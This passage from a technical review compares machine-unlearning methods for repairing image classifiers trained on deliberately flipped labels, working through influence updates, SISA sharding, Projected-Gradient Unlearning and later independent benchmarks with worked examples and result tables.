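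Influence updates and fine-tuning differed much more in a privacy test. Warnecke and colleagues inserted a sentence containing a made-up telephone number many times into the text of *Alice in Wonderland* and trained a language model on it. After either influence update, an attacker could no longer extract the number. After one epoch of fine-tuning on corrected text, the model's general accuracy was excellent, but an attacker could often still extract the number. Fine-tuning can therefore restore accuracy while leaving traces of the bad data, which matters more for privacy than for repair.

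### Why the updates fail when many labels change

The one-weight example suggests one reason the influence update failed at 10,000 flips. The update uses gradients and curvature measured at the poisoned model, which become less reliable as the corrected model gets further away. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) measured this error for logistic regression by deleting groups of up to 25% of the training samples. The influence estimates ranked the groups' effects almost correctly (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99) but usually understated their size.

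Much of that error came from computing the Hessian on the full training set, including the deleted samples. Recomputing it without those samples gave much better estimates on most of the datasets. Relabelling avoids this problem in logistic regression, because the Hessian depends on the inputs and predicted probabilities but not on the labels. Influence updates to a linear model should therefore be more accurate for relabelling many samples than for deleting them, so the poor result on CIFAR-10 probably has other causes too.

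One cause is that influence functions are less accurate for neural networks. When Koh and Liang removed single samples from the training data of a small image network, the predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes. But they measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing parameters rather than retraining from scratch. Basu, Pope and Feizi tested a wider range of networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) and found that the estimates were fairly accurate for small networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones.

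Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch mainly to three sources:

- Retraining starts from random parameters and may reach a different minimum, whereas an influence estimate describes a change near the existing one.
- Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so some of the change after retraining reflects longer training rather than the missing sample.

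For most networks, the error from assuming a constant rate of change was at least ten times smaller than these differences. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate what happens if the model loses a sample but otherwise keeps its predictions close to the current ones, rather than what happens if it is retrained. This estimate is useful for tracing the effect of a single image, but less suitable for repairing a model trained on thousands of flipped labels, because many of that model's current predictions are wrong and should change.

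The fine-tuning result supports this explanation. Fine-tuning recalculates the gradient after every batch and does not use the influence approximation, yet it also fell short at 10,000 flips, so the approximation cannot be the whole problem. All three methods make a short correction to the poisoned network, which may be too little when a fifth of the labels were wrong. The two influence updates also left the convolutional layers unchanged, which may have made recovery harder if the flips had damaged the features as well as the final scores. Warnecke and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

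### Why sharding saved no time

Warnecke and colleagues also tried SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed in an earlier paper also called *Machine Unlearning*. The developer divides the training set into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. To unlearn a sample, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves a copy of the model before each new slice. Retraining can then resume from the last copy saved before the unwanted sample was added.

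Sharding works well for a few deletions. Bourtoule and colleagues split a set of shopping records into 20 shards of 50 slices each and removed eight samples 4.63 times as fast as full retraining would have. But if K samples are spread at random over S shards, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is (1 − 1/S)^K, which falls quickly as K rises. For 20 shards and 60 samples it is under 5%, so about 95% of the shards need retraining. With 150 samples, there is less than a 1% chance that even one shard needs no retraining.

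The smallest attack on CIFAR-10 had 2,500 flips, an average of 125 in each of 20 shards. Every model therefore needed retraining, and slicing could save little of that work because the earliest slices almost certainly contained flips. SISA was the slowest method tested. It also had the lowest accuracy, presumably because each model learned from only a fraction of the images, but its accuracy did not fall as the number of flips rose, because the models were retrained on corrected labels.

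Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for privacy requests and explicitly excluded poisoning. They suggest putting samples that are likely to need deletion in the same shards, so that fewer shards are affected. A developer who knows who supplied each label could apply the same idea by keeping all the samples an annotator labeled in one shard. If one annotator turned out to have flipped thousands of labels, only that shard's model would need retraining. The developer would have to plan this before training, whereas influence updates can start from a model trained in the ordinary way.

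## Unlearning flipped samples without their true labels

A defender can know that a label is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, a reviewer who only checks whether each picture shows the animal named on its label can identify flipped labels but not correct them. The defender then cannot use the influence updates of Warnecke and colleagues, which require the true label of every flipped sample.

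Hoang and colleagues designed Projected-Gradient Unlearning (PGU) to work without true labels. PGU trains the poisoned network further on the flipped samples alone. It lowers the probability of each wrong label and restricts the parameter changes to directions that should hardly affect the retain set. On their CIFAR-10 network, trained with half the labels flipped, PGU raised test accuracy from 45.36% to 83.12%, compared with 86.86% for the retraining baseline.

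### Training on a label known to be wrong

Ordinary training minimises −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to a sample's label. For a flipped sample, whose label is wrong, the main part of PGU's loss is −log(1 − p). This loss is near zero when p is small and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Hoang and colleagues add a small constant inside the logarithm to avoid extreme values at the start, when the model may be almost certain of the wrong label.

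Suppose the model sees a picture of a cat, and the defender knows only that its label, "dog", is wrong:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Prediction with "dog" ruled out | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gradient with respect to the logit | −0.45 | +0.60 | −0.15 |
| Probability after one step of size 1 on the logits | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

A step against the gradient lowers the dog score and raises the cat score three times as much as it raises the truck score. After one step the model favours "cat", even though nobody supplied that label.

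In ordinary training, the gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the label. Here, the label is replaced by the model's own prediction with "dog" removed and the other probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. The gradient is therefore the same as if the picture were labelled "75% cat, 25% truck". Those proportions come from what the model has learned from other images. If the model had given "truck" a higher probability than "cat", the same step would have favoured "truck".

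This is less likely to go wrong with a paired flip than the example may suggest. The other cats in the training set are labeled either "cat" or "dog", so a model that unlearns "dog" for a flipped cat should move most of the probability to "cat". Hoang and colleagues measured only the final accuracy, not how often the model ranked the true class second.

A more obvious way to unlearn a label is gradient ascent, which increases the ordinary loss on it. In the example, this gives a gradient of −0.30 for cat, +0.40 for dog and −0.10 for truck, which has exactly the same proportions as the gradient of PGU's loss but a different size. If p is the probability the model gives the wrong label, the gradient on that label's logit under gradient ascent is 1 − p. It is only 0.01 when the model is 99% sure of the wrong label, and rises to 0.99 when p has fallen to 1%. With PGU's loss the gradient is p,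 which is large for a memorised label and shrinks as the label loses its probability, so a long run is less likely to wreck the model.

### Negative learning and complementary labels

The main part of the loss that Hoang and colleagues describe as novel already existed under the name negative learning. *NLNL* (Kim, Yim and colleagues, 2019) used −log(1 − p) to train a network from scratch on data with unknown label errors. For each image, the method repeatedly drew a random class other than the given label and trained the network to predict that the image did not belong to that class.

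A class drawn at random from those other than the given label can be the true class only if the given label is wrong, and in a ten-class task the chance is then one in nine. At a flip rate of 40%, ordinary training therefore gives the network wrong information 40% of the time, while negative learning does so about 4.4% of the time. But each correct statement in negative learning is less informative, since "not a bird" leaves eight other wrong classes.

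Kim and colleagues therefore added two stages. They continued negative learning only on samples whose given label had a probability above 1/c, where c is the number of classes, and then trained in the ordinary way on samples whose given label had a probability above 0.5. They treated the remaining images as unlabelled and used a newly trained network to label them. With 45% of the CIFAR-10 labels randomly flipped, final accuracy was 91.17% with all the stages and 72.53% when they filtered the samples with negative learning alone.

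One of their tests combined the cat–dog paired flip with one-way flips in three other classes. At a flip rate of 40% in these five classes, a 34-layer ResNet scored 80.11% with ordinary training and 89.86% with the full procedure. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2021) found in *Joint Negative and Positive Learning for Noisy Labels* that paired flips still cause difficulty because the network splits its probability between "cat" and "dog" on these images. The wrong label then stays above the threshold of 1/c, and the second stage filters out almost nothing.

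PGU avoids this difficulty because the defender supplies a list of the wrong labels. It also avoids the slow start of negative learning when there are many classes. In an untrained network, the push towards the true class is 1/90 with ten classes and 1/9,900 with a hundred. Kim and colleagues had to use 110 random classes per image to compensate in the hundred-class case. PGU starts from a trained network, in which a plausible true class can receive most of the push however many classes there are.

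A complementary label names a class that a sample does not belong to. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) asked in *Learning from Complementary Labels* how well a model can learn from these labels alone. With two classes, a complementary label is as good as an ordinary one, because "not a dog" means "cat". PGU's loss also becomes ordinary training on the true label when there are two classes, so a test on two-class medical data cannot show that the method works without true labels.

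With more classes, a complementary label gives less information. If ten classes are equally likely, ruling out one gives log₂(10/9), or 0.15 bits, while the true label gives 3.32 bits. Ishida and colleagues trained linear models on MNIST, using 500 images per class for both training and choosing settings. Accuracy was about 95% with three classes but 56% to 59% with ten. Ten digits are harder to tell apart than three, but weak labels probably explain most of the drop, since Khan and Abusaqer's logistic regression reached 90% when trained on 8,000 ordinary MNIST labels.

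Ishida and colleagues used different loss functions from PGU's, chosen so that the average loss on complementary labels is an unbiased estimate of the ordinary classification loss if every wrong class is equally likely to be the one ruled out. A paired flip violates this condition because it always mislabels a cat as "dog".

PGU can do much better than a model trained only on complementary labels because it does not have to learn the classes from those labels. The network has already learned much about cats, dogs and trucks from the correctly labelled images, so "not a dog" only has to help it choose between a few plausible classes. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) still uses this idea in training, applying negative learning to images it detects as belonging to none of the dataset's classes. These images have no correct label, but "not a dog"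 is still true of them.

### The entropy term

The other part of PGU's loss uses entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. It is zero when the model is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. For privacy, Hoang and colleagues want high entropy on the forget set, so that the model doesn't strongly favor any class for the deleted records. They want low entropy for flipped labels, so that the model confidently predicts one class other than the wrong label.

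Lowering the entropy is most useful near the end. Once "dog" has almost no probability, −log(1 − p) has almost no gradient, but the model may still assign 75% to "cat" and 25% to "truck". Lowering the entropy then raises the cat score and reduces the truck score by the same amount. Earlier, it works against the repair, because while "dog" is still ahead, the quickest way to lower the entropy is to make "dog" even more probable. With a weight of 0.2, this effect is small, reducing the push against "dog" from 0.60 to 0.55 in the example above.

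The sign of this term is unclear. As printed, the formula adds λ times the entropy to the loss, so minimising the loss with a positive λ lowers the entropy. In the accompanying text, a positive λ instead raises entropy for privacy, and a negative λ lowers it for poisoning. Hoang and colleagues report using λ = 0.2 "for all experiments".

If the formula is right, this setting suits flipped labels but does the opposite of what Hoang and colleagues intended for privacy. The setting suits privacy if the text is right, but it then pushes the poisoned network towards uncertain predictions. The version published at WACV 2024, a computer vision conference, has the same formula and setting. A reimplementation of PGU from the paper should use the sign that lowers entropy on the flipped samples.

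### Protecting the retain set

Training the network to predict "dog" less on thousands of images could also change its predictions on all the others. PGU limits this side effect with a technique from continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in turn and should not forget the earlier ones. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) based the technique on a simple property of gradients.

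A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights. For a single sample, the gradient for each output's weights is a multiple of x, so training on the sample moves the weights along x. Moving the weights at right angles to another input leaves the layer's output for that input unchanged. A network can therefore learn something new without changing its outputs for old inputs if every update is at right angles to those inputs.

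PGU applies this in five steps:

1. After training, run the training images through the network and collect the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix R. For a convolutional layer, the inputs are small patches of the image or feature map that the layer processes.
2. Calculate RRᵀ (R multiplied by its transpose) and use singular value decomposition to find its main directions. The decomposition gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the inputs point along it. The defender stores these results, which are fairly small because an input usually has fewer than 1,000 dimensions.
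3. Once the forget set is known, run its images through the network, calculate the same kind of matrix for them and subtract it from RRᵀ. This leaves the matrix for the retain set.
4. Decompose the remaining matrix and protect its strongest directions, adding them one by one until their singular values make up a share γ of the total. These directions form the columns of a matrix M. Hoang and colleagues used γ = 0.95 for the small CIFAR-10 network.
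5. At each update, replace the gradient g with g − gMMᵀ, which removes the part that lies along the protected directions.

In a two-dimensional example, a layer has two inputs and the training set has two samples. The retained sample has inputs (3, 4) and the flipped one has inputs (2, 1). With rows separated by semicolons, the matrix RRᵀ is [13, 14; 14, 17]. Subtracting the flipped sample's contribution, [4, 2; 2, 1], leaves [9, 12; 12, 16]. The only direction in this matrix with a singular value above zero is (0.6, 0.8), the direction of the retained sample.

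Now suppose the gradient for one output is (2, 1), along the flipped sample's input. Its component along the protected direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the protected part is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Removing it leaves (0.8, −0.6). A step of size 1 against this remainder changes the output for the retained sample by 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. It lowers the output for the flipped sample by 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1, whereas the full gradient would have lowered it by 5, so the protection removes four fifths of the intended effect.

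Real inputs have some component in every direction, so γ sets how much of the network stays fixed. Hoang and colleagues tested this by removing 1,000 correctly labelled images from the same small CIFAR-10 network. With γ between 0.85 and 0.98, the results were almost identical to those of retraining. At 0.995, too little of the network could change, and it misclassified only 1.1% of the forget set, compared with 9.6% after retraining. At 0.75, so much could change that test error doubled to about 19%.

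### The exception in the last layer

Projection works badly when the flipped samples resemble the retained ones. If the flipped sample in the example had inputs (6, 8), its gradient would lie entirely along the protected direction, and the subtraction would remove all of it. A mislabelled cat has much the same features as any other cat, so a paired flip comes close to this case.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *TRGP*, give a simple example of how gradient projection can prevent learning. A network learns one task, then a second with the same labels but the sign of every input reversed. The best weights for the second task are the first task's weights with their signs reversed. But both tasks' inputs span the same directions, so projection removes the whole gradient and the network learns nothing from the second task.

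Their solution, Trust Region Gradient Projection, allows the network to recombine the protected part of the weights instead of leaving it fixed. For a weight matrix W and protected directions M, the layer uses

W − WMMᵀ + WMQMᵀ

where Q is a small square matrix that the network learns. If Q is the identity matrix, the last two terms cancel and the weights stay as they were. Hoang and colleagues use this method in the last layer, where the network turns features into class scores, and plain projection in all the others.

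In continual learning, each new task has its own Q, so earlier tasks can keep their old weights. But a repaired classifier must use the same weights for every picture, so any change to Q also affects the retained images. If the protected parts of the ten classes' weight vectors are linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others), some Q can turn them into any other ten vectors in the protected space, which leaves the last layer with little formal protection.

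This may be an advantage for flipped labels, since the poisoned network's cat and dog scores need to change for all cats and dogs, and a comparison with privacy removal suggests that it is. When Hoang and colleagues removed correctly labelled images from the same network in batches, test accuracy dropped sharply after 1,100 images per class, or 22% of the training set. With flipped labels, PGU could process 50% of the training set. Unlearning the wrong "dog" label on a cat image is consistent with what the network learns from the retained cats, whereas unlearning a correct "cat" label conflicts with it. The exception in the last layer may have helped too, but Hoang and colleagues did not test PGU on flipped labels without it.

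### Results on CIFAR-10

The main test uses a network with three convolutional layers, two linear layers and 5.7 million parameters. Hoang and colleagues split the 10,000 test images into 5,000 for testing and 5,000 for validation, which they used to decide when to stop. They compared PGU with both influence updates from Warnecke and colleagues. The table gives test accuracy, with the recovery fraction in brackets.

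| Labels flipped | Poisoned | First-order update | Second-order update | PGU | Retraining baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 86.07% | 86.56% (0.13) | 87.43% (0.36) | 87.95% (0.50) | 89.81% |
| 10,000 | 79.32% | 83.77% (0.46) | 84.13% (0.50) | 86.87% (0.79) | 88.89% |
| 15,000 | 69.69% | 79.68% (0.53) | 79.80% (0.53) | 85.46% (0.83) | 88.69% |
| 20,000 | 56.78% | 74.11% (0.56) | 74.28% (0.57) | 85.13% (0.92) | 87.68% |
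| 25,000 | 45.36% | 67.98% (0.55) | 68.28% (0.55) | 83.12% (0.91) | 86.86% |

As the poisoning gets worse, PGU's recovery fraction rises from 50% to about 91%, even though its accuracy falls from 87.95% to 83.12%. The fraction rises because the total damage grows from 4 points to 41, while PGU always ends between 1.9 and 3.7 points below the retraining baseline. A mildly poisoned network has only a few points to regain, and PGU may fail to recover half of them.

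The influence updates reversed little more than half of the damage, even though they used the true labels. With 25,000 flips, PGU scored about 15 points higher than either influence update. PGU can recalculate its gradient many times as the network changes, so it does not depend on a single estimate made at the poisoned parameters. It also updates the convolutional layers, which Warnecke and colleagues left unchanged in their own experiments.

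The repeated updates may matter more than the extra layers. In a privacy test on the same network, Hoang and colleagues measured how well an attacker could tell whether an image had been in the training set. The score, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.659 before unlearning, 0.507 after PGU updated all five layers and 0.509 after it updated only the two linear layers. But that test used correct labels, and undoing the effect of flipped labels may require different changes to the network.

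The comparison leaves out the simplest alternatives. Warnecke and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning on corrected labels worked about as well as their influence updates. A defender without the true labels could still fine-tune the poisoned network on the retain set, whose labels are all correct if the list of flips is complete. Hoang and colleagues did not try this on flipped labels, so the table shows that PGU beats influence updates but not that it beats fine-tuning. *MUBox* (2025), an independent evaluation of unlearning methods, found that some remove the effects of poisoning better than others.

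PGU also saves less time when many labels are wrong, because it trains on the forget set. Removing 1,000 images from this network took about 160 to 180 seconds, compared with about 1,000 seconds for retraining. With 25,000 flips, the forget set is as large as the retain set. Hoang and colleagues planned up to 100 epochs for unlearning and 200 for training from scratch. If PGU ran for all 100, it would process half as many images as retraining. Stopping early would save more time, but Hoang and colleagues don't report times for the label-flip tests.

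### A second dataset, and the missing error bars

The CIFAR-10 results come from a single small network. Hoang and colleagues also tested PGU with ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. Trained on correct labels, ResNet-18 reached 48.18% test accuracy.

| Labels flipped | Poisoned | PGU | Retraining baseline | PGU's recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 44.06% | 45.38% | 46.40% | 0.56 |
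| 20,000 | 39.76% | 44.34% | 45.30% | 0.83 |
| 30,000 | 34.42% | 43.60% | 43.90% | 0.97 |
| 40,000 | 28.70% | 42.50% | 42.34% | 1.01 |
| 50,000 | 22.40% | 41.14% | 39.48% | 1.10 |

PGU scored higher than retraining when at least 40% of the labels were wrong. It can do better because retraining discards the flipped images. Losing half the images lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on TinyImageNet, compared with 3.3 on CIFAR-10. The poisoned network had trained on all 100,000 images and probably learned useful shapes and textures even from those with wrong labels. PGU can keep these features and change how the network uses them.

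Neither table has error bars, although Hoang and colleagues report means and standard deviations over five runs for several other experiments. When they removed correctly labelled images from the small CIFAR-10 network, PGU's test error had a standard deviation of about 1 point. If the variation was similar in the label-flip experiments, a change of one standard deviation at 5,000 flips would move the recovery fraction from 0.50 to about 0.24 or 0.77. At 25,000 flips, the same change would move it by only about 0.02.

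The large recovery at half the data and PGU's lead over the influence updates there are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one run. The result for 5,000 flips is much less certain. On TinyImageNet, PGU's lead of 0.16 points over retraining at 40,000 flips is too small to mean anything, and more runs are needed to confirm its lead of 1.66 points at 50,000 flips.

### What the defender still has to know

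PGU does not use the true labels of the flipped samples, but it relies on a good deal of other information. Most importantly, Hoang and colleagues gave it a complete list of the flipped samples, with no correctly labeled samples included. When half the labels in each class of a pair are wrong, the labels alone cannot tell the two classes apart, so the information that makes recovery possible at that flip rate has to come from the list.

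If the list of flipped samples is complete, every other label is correct, so a defender facing 25,000 flips in CIFAR-10 still has 25,000 correctly labeled images. PGU does not train on this retain set, so it can still work if the defender no longer has it. But before deleting the training images, the defender must have run them through the network and stored the resulting statistics. The label flips do not make these statistics wrong, because they describe the inputs, not the labels.

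Stopping early also requires some correct labels. If PGU runs for too long, the network overfits to the unlearning, so Hoang and colleagues decide when to stop by comparing validation accuracy with accuracy on the forget set or with chance. Their 5,000 validation images come from the standard test set and have true labels. A defender who still has the retain set can set aside part of it for validation, but one who has deleted it needs another labelled set.

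Complementary labels could sometimes replace this validation set. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, showed how to choose between models without any ordinary labels. With ten classes and wrong labels chosen uniformly at random, a model with error rate e will predict the wrong label for e/9 of the samples. The defender can therefore keep some flipped samples out of the unlearning, measure the share for which the model predicts the wrong label, and multiply it by nine to estimate the error rate. This estimate fails with a paired flip because it counts only confusion within the pair and misses other errors, such as classifying a cat as a frog.

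A defender who knows the paired pattern learns even more, because they can use it to work out every true label. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes such patterns with a matrix of the probabilities that a sample of each true class receives each wrong label, and proves that a learner can recover the best classifier for the true labels if this matrix is invertible. If the attacker paired all ten classes, each row of the matrix has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so inverting the matrix swaps the labels back.

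The defender doesn't need to know the pairs in advance. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating the matrix from a small set of easily recognised examples, such as ten per class. For a strict paired flip, one flipped image for each wrong label would be enough, so a defender could correct all 25,000 labels in the CIFAR-10 experiment after looking at ten images.

Training a new network on the corrected labels would give about 90.16% accuracy, which is what Hoang and colleagues measured when all the labels were correct. That is 7 points higher than PGU and 3 points higher than the retraining baseline, which discards the flipped images. Training on corrected labels would take longer than PGU and require the full training set, but a defender with the images and the time has little reason to unlearn a paired flip if the list of flipped images is complete.

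PGU should be more useful when the flips follow no fixed pattern. Under symmetric flips, correcting 25,000 labels by hand would mean looking at every image, which would make the network's second choice valuable. Hoang and colleagues tested only flips between pairs of classes, so their results do not show how often that second choice would be right.

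## Independent tests of unlearning methods on flipped labels

Two later evaluations covered a wider range of repair methods than Hoang and colleagues did. In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei tested PGU and many other methods on paired flips. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, Santana and Cordeiro compared fine-tuning with four alternatives on several kinds of wrong label. PGU did worse than in its original tests, and fine-tuning did about as well as most of the more complicated methods.

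### The methods under test

All the methods in this section start from the poisoned model and a list of the flipped samples. All seven described here except gradient ascent also train on the retain set.

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the retain set alone, which leaves out the flipped samples. It relies on neural networks' tendency to lose what they learned from data no longer in the training set.

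Gradient ascent, also called NegGrad, trains only on the forget set and increases the loss on the flipped labels. The gradient grows as the model assigns less probability to a wrong label, which makes long runs risky.

Random relabelling gives every flipped sample a label drawn at random from all the classes, then trains the network on these samples and the retain set. If 40% of the cats in CIFAR-10 are labelled "dog", random relabelling reduces the share of "dog" labels on cats to about 4% and raises the share of "cat" labels from 60% to 64%. In effect, it turns a paired flip into symmetric flips, which are much easier for a network to overcome because each wrong label is rare. The method doesn't need the true labels.

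SalUn (saliency unlearning) restricts which weights may change. It calculates the gradient of the loss on the forget set and marks the weights where this gradient is largest. According to *MUBox*, it then trains with random labels and updates only the marked weights. Santana and Cordeiro describe this step as gradient ascent on the marked weights and ordinary training on the others, so the two evaluations may not have tested the same procedure.

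ℓ1-sparsity removes some of the network's weights and then fine-tunes the rest on the retain set, with a penalty on the sum of their absolute values. The penalty pushes many weights to zero, which presumably leaves the network less room to store individual wrong labels.

SCRUB uses two copies of the poisoned model, a fixed "teacher" and a "student" that it trains. The student learns to match both the labels and the teacher's probabilities on the retain set, and to differ from the teacher as much as possible on the forget set. Kurmanji and colleagues introduced SCRUB in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* and described it as the only method consistently among the best in all three uses they tested, including repairing confusion between mislabelled classes.

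MUNBa computes one gradient for forgetting and another for retention, then uses a formula from bargaining theory to find a step that balances them. This prevents the forgetting gradient from dominating the update, as it can in plain gradient ascent.

### Paired flips in MUBox

*MUBox* puts 23 unlearning methods, including full retraining and SISA, into a common test environment. For the label-flip test, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which had reached 93.24% test accuracy with correct labels. They divided the ten classes into five pairs: airplane and truck, automobile and ship, bird and horse, cat and frog, deer and dog. They then flipped 250 or 500 labels in each class, for a total of 2,500 (5%) or 5,000 (10%). Every method received the complete list of flips.

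The tests measured accuracy on the test set and on the forget set, with forget-set predictions scored against the flipped labels. High forget-set accuracy is bad because it means the model still predicts "frog" for the cats labelled "frog".

| Method | 2,500 flips | 5,000 flips |
|---|---|---|
| PGU | Test accuracy restored, but the model still predicted the flipped labels | Test accuracy fell |
| ℓ1-sparsity and both influence updates | Test accuracy restored, but the model still predicted the flipped labels | Competitive test accuracy, fewer flipped labels predicted |
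| SCRUB and SalUn | Among the most effective on both measures | Competitive test accuracy, fewer flipped labels predicted |

Several other methods stopped the model from predicting the flipped labels only by damaging the whole model. One was Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set.

The middle row of the table is odd because these methods left the flipped labels in place at 2,500 flips but reduced them at 5,000, although more flips should be harder to remove. The results for the influence updates are hard to interpret because *MUBox* does not specify whether they received the true labels. When Li, Thuraisingham and Wei used the second-order update to delete 1,000 correctly labelled images, it barely changed the network, which still classified every deleted image correctly. They suggest that a well-trained network has gradients close to zero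 on its training data, which leaves almost nothing for the update to use. An update that swaps a wrong label for the true one avoids this problem because the gradients for the two labels still differ greatly, however well the network fits the wrong one. If the influence updates had the true labels, they had information that PGU and SCRUB lacked.

### Why PGU may have done worse

PGU's loss of accuracy at 5,000 flips conflicts with its original results, where it improved networks with 5,000 to 25,000 flips, and any explanation for the difference is conjecture.

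Hoang and colleagues used a different network on CIFAR-10, one with five layers. But they also repaired a ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, so the architecture alone is unlikely to be the reason.

Unsuitable settings are a more plausible explanation. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei took each method's settings from its original paper, but the best share of directions to protect and the best moment to stop may depend on the network. In another test, they deleted 500 correctly labelled images from a model with a different architecture, MobileViT, trained on 50 TinyImageNet classes. PGU reduced its test accuracy from 59.88% to 8.12%. On CIFAR-10, PGU reduced accuracy by less than half a point when deleting 1,000 correctly labelled images. The large drop on TinyImageNet after deleting so few images was probably due to the wrong settings.

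Falcao and Cordeiro found in *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* that the way researchers crop, mirror or otherwise vary the training images can significantly change how well fine-tuning, random relabelling and SalUn work.

The third possibility is that Li, Thuraisingham and Wei used the privacy version of PGU's loss instead of the version for poisoning. They mention only "an unlearning loss". The privacy version would push the network towards uncertainty on thousands of ordinary photographs, and the harm would probably grow with the number of flips. The mistake would be easy to make because the formula and the text of the original paper disagree about the sign of the entropy term.

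The test therefore gives little reason to think PGU's principle is wrong, but it shows that other researchers could not reproduce the original performance with the published settings.

### Test accuracy and accuracy on the flipped labels

At 2,500 flips, PGU restored test accuracy, but the network still predicted the flipped labels for the poisoned images. Test accuracy is measured on different images, so a network can predict "frog" for 250 cat images it has memorised and still predict "cat" for nearly every other cat. The CLIP model mentioned earlier behaved somewhat like this.

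A network retrained without the flipped images should classify them about as well as test images. If its test accuracy is 93%, it will get about 7% of them wrong, and only some of those errors will match the flipped labels. On the second measure, a completely repaired network should therefore agree with the flipped labels on a few percent of the forget set.

A low score on the flipped labels is not enough by itself to conclude that unlearning worked, because a broken network that classifies every image as a ship will also match few of those labels.

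Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, warn against judging unlearning by performance on the forget set, because the right value depends on what the set contains. A model retrained without a whole class should fail on that class, while a model retrained without a few random images should still classify most of them correctly. Flipped labels are easier to judge because the expected result is known.

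Test accuracy matters more for repairing a classifier than removing its memorised errors, because those errors do harm only if the same photographs, or near copies, appear again when the classifier is in use. That could happen if a company uses its classifier to sort the archive that the training images came from.

### Fine-tuning against four alternatives

Santana and Cordeiro tested fine-tuning, gradient ascent, random relabelling, SalUn and MUNBa. They trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with some labels wrong, then gave each method a complete list of the wrong labels and ran it for ten epochs. They repeated each of these experiments three times and did not adjust the settings to the type of error.

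The test closest to a cat–dog attack used a standard pattern from label-noise research. It relabels some cats as dogs and some dogs as cats, as well as some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses. At a flip rate of 40% in the five affected classes (cat, dog, truck, bird and deer), about 10,000 of the 50,000 labels are wrong.

They also used Food-101N, a collection of about 310,000 food photographs in 101 classes. An estimated 20% of its labels are wrong, though nobody flipped them on purpose. The forget set was a list of suspect samples that comes with the dataset. The table gives test accuracy, with the recovery fraction in brackets.

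| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% flips | Food-101N | Food-101N, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the wrong labels | 89.36% | 71.30% | 703 |
| Gradient ascent | 89.53% (0.04) | 71.19% (−0.04) | 9 |
| MUNBa | 92.19% (0.72) | 72.75% (0.50) | 91 |
| Random relabelling | 92.39% (0.77) | 73.10% (0.62) | 41 |
| SalUn | 92.58% (0.82) | 72.86% (0.54) | 45 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.79% (0.88) | 72.84% (0.53) | 36 |
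| Retraining baseline | 93.27% | 74.19% | 422 |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning had the highest average of the five methods, but its lead over SalUn was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. It is therefore safer to conclude that added complexity brought no benefit than that fine-tuning was better.

Gradient ascent achieved almost nothing, partly because Santana and Cordeiro gave it a learning rate 130 times lower than the other methods' to stop it from diverging. Their experiment shows only that gradient ascent does little at such a low learning rate. But stronger versions are risky. In one experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, gradient ascent with even lower learning rates reduced a ResNet-18 to 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing.

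On Food-101N, gradient ascent was slightly worse than the original model, and the other four methods closed between 50% and 62% of a gap of only 2.9 points. Santana and Cordeiro ran each method once on this dataset, so differences of a few tenths of a point among those four mean little. The paper's summary makes these results sound more impressive than they are, describing all the methods as close to retraining and substantially better than the original model. The time savings are much clearer, as fine-tuning took about a twelfth as long as retraining.

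### Higher rates of wrong labels

Santana and Cordeiro also tested symmetric flips at rates of up to 80% and image-dependent errors, where the chance and kind of error depend on the image as well as its class. Human errors tend to be image-dependent, because people mislabel confusing images more often than clear ones.

| Wrong labels | Fine-tuning | Random relabelling | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 20% | 92.05% | 92.33% | 92.41% |
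| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 50% | 87.93% | 88.97% | 88.96% |
| CIFAR-10, image-dependent, 50% | 88.11% | 89.28% | 89.26% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 50% | 61.64% | 62.57% | 62.25% |
| CIFAR-100, image-dependent, 50% | 62.62% | 63.92% | 63.37% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 80% | 76.79% | 76.07% | 76.19% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 80% | 36.48% | 32.09% | 30.70% |

When half the labels were wrong, random relabelling beat fine-tuning by about one point in all four tests, though some of these leads are within the variation between runs. The largest lead overall was 3.65 points, on CIFAR-100 with 30% image-dependent errors. Santana and Cordeiro suggest that relabelling breaks the memorised link between an image and its wrong label, whereas fine-tuning only lets it fade.

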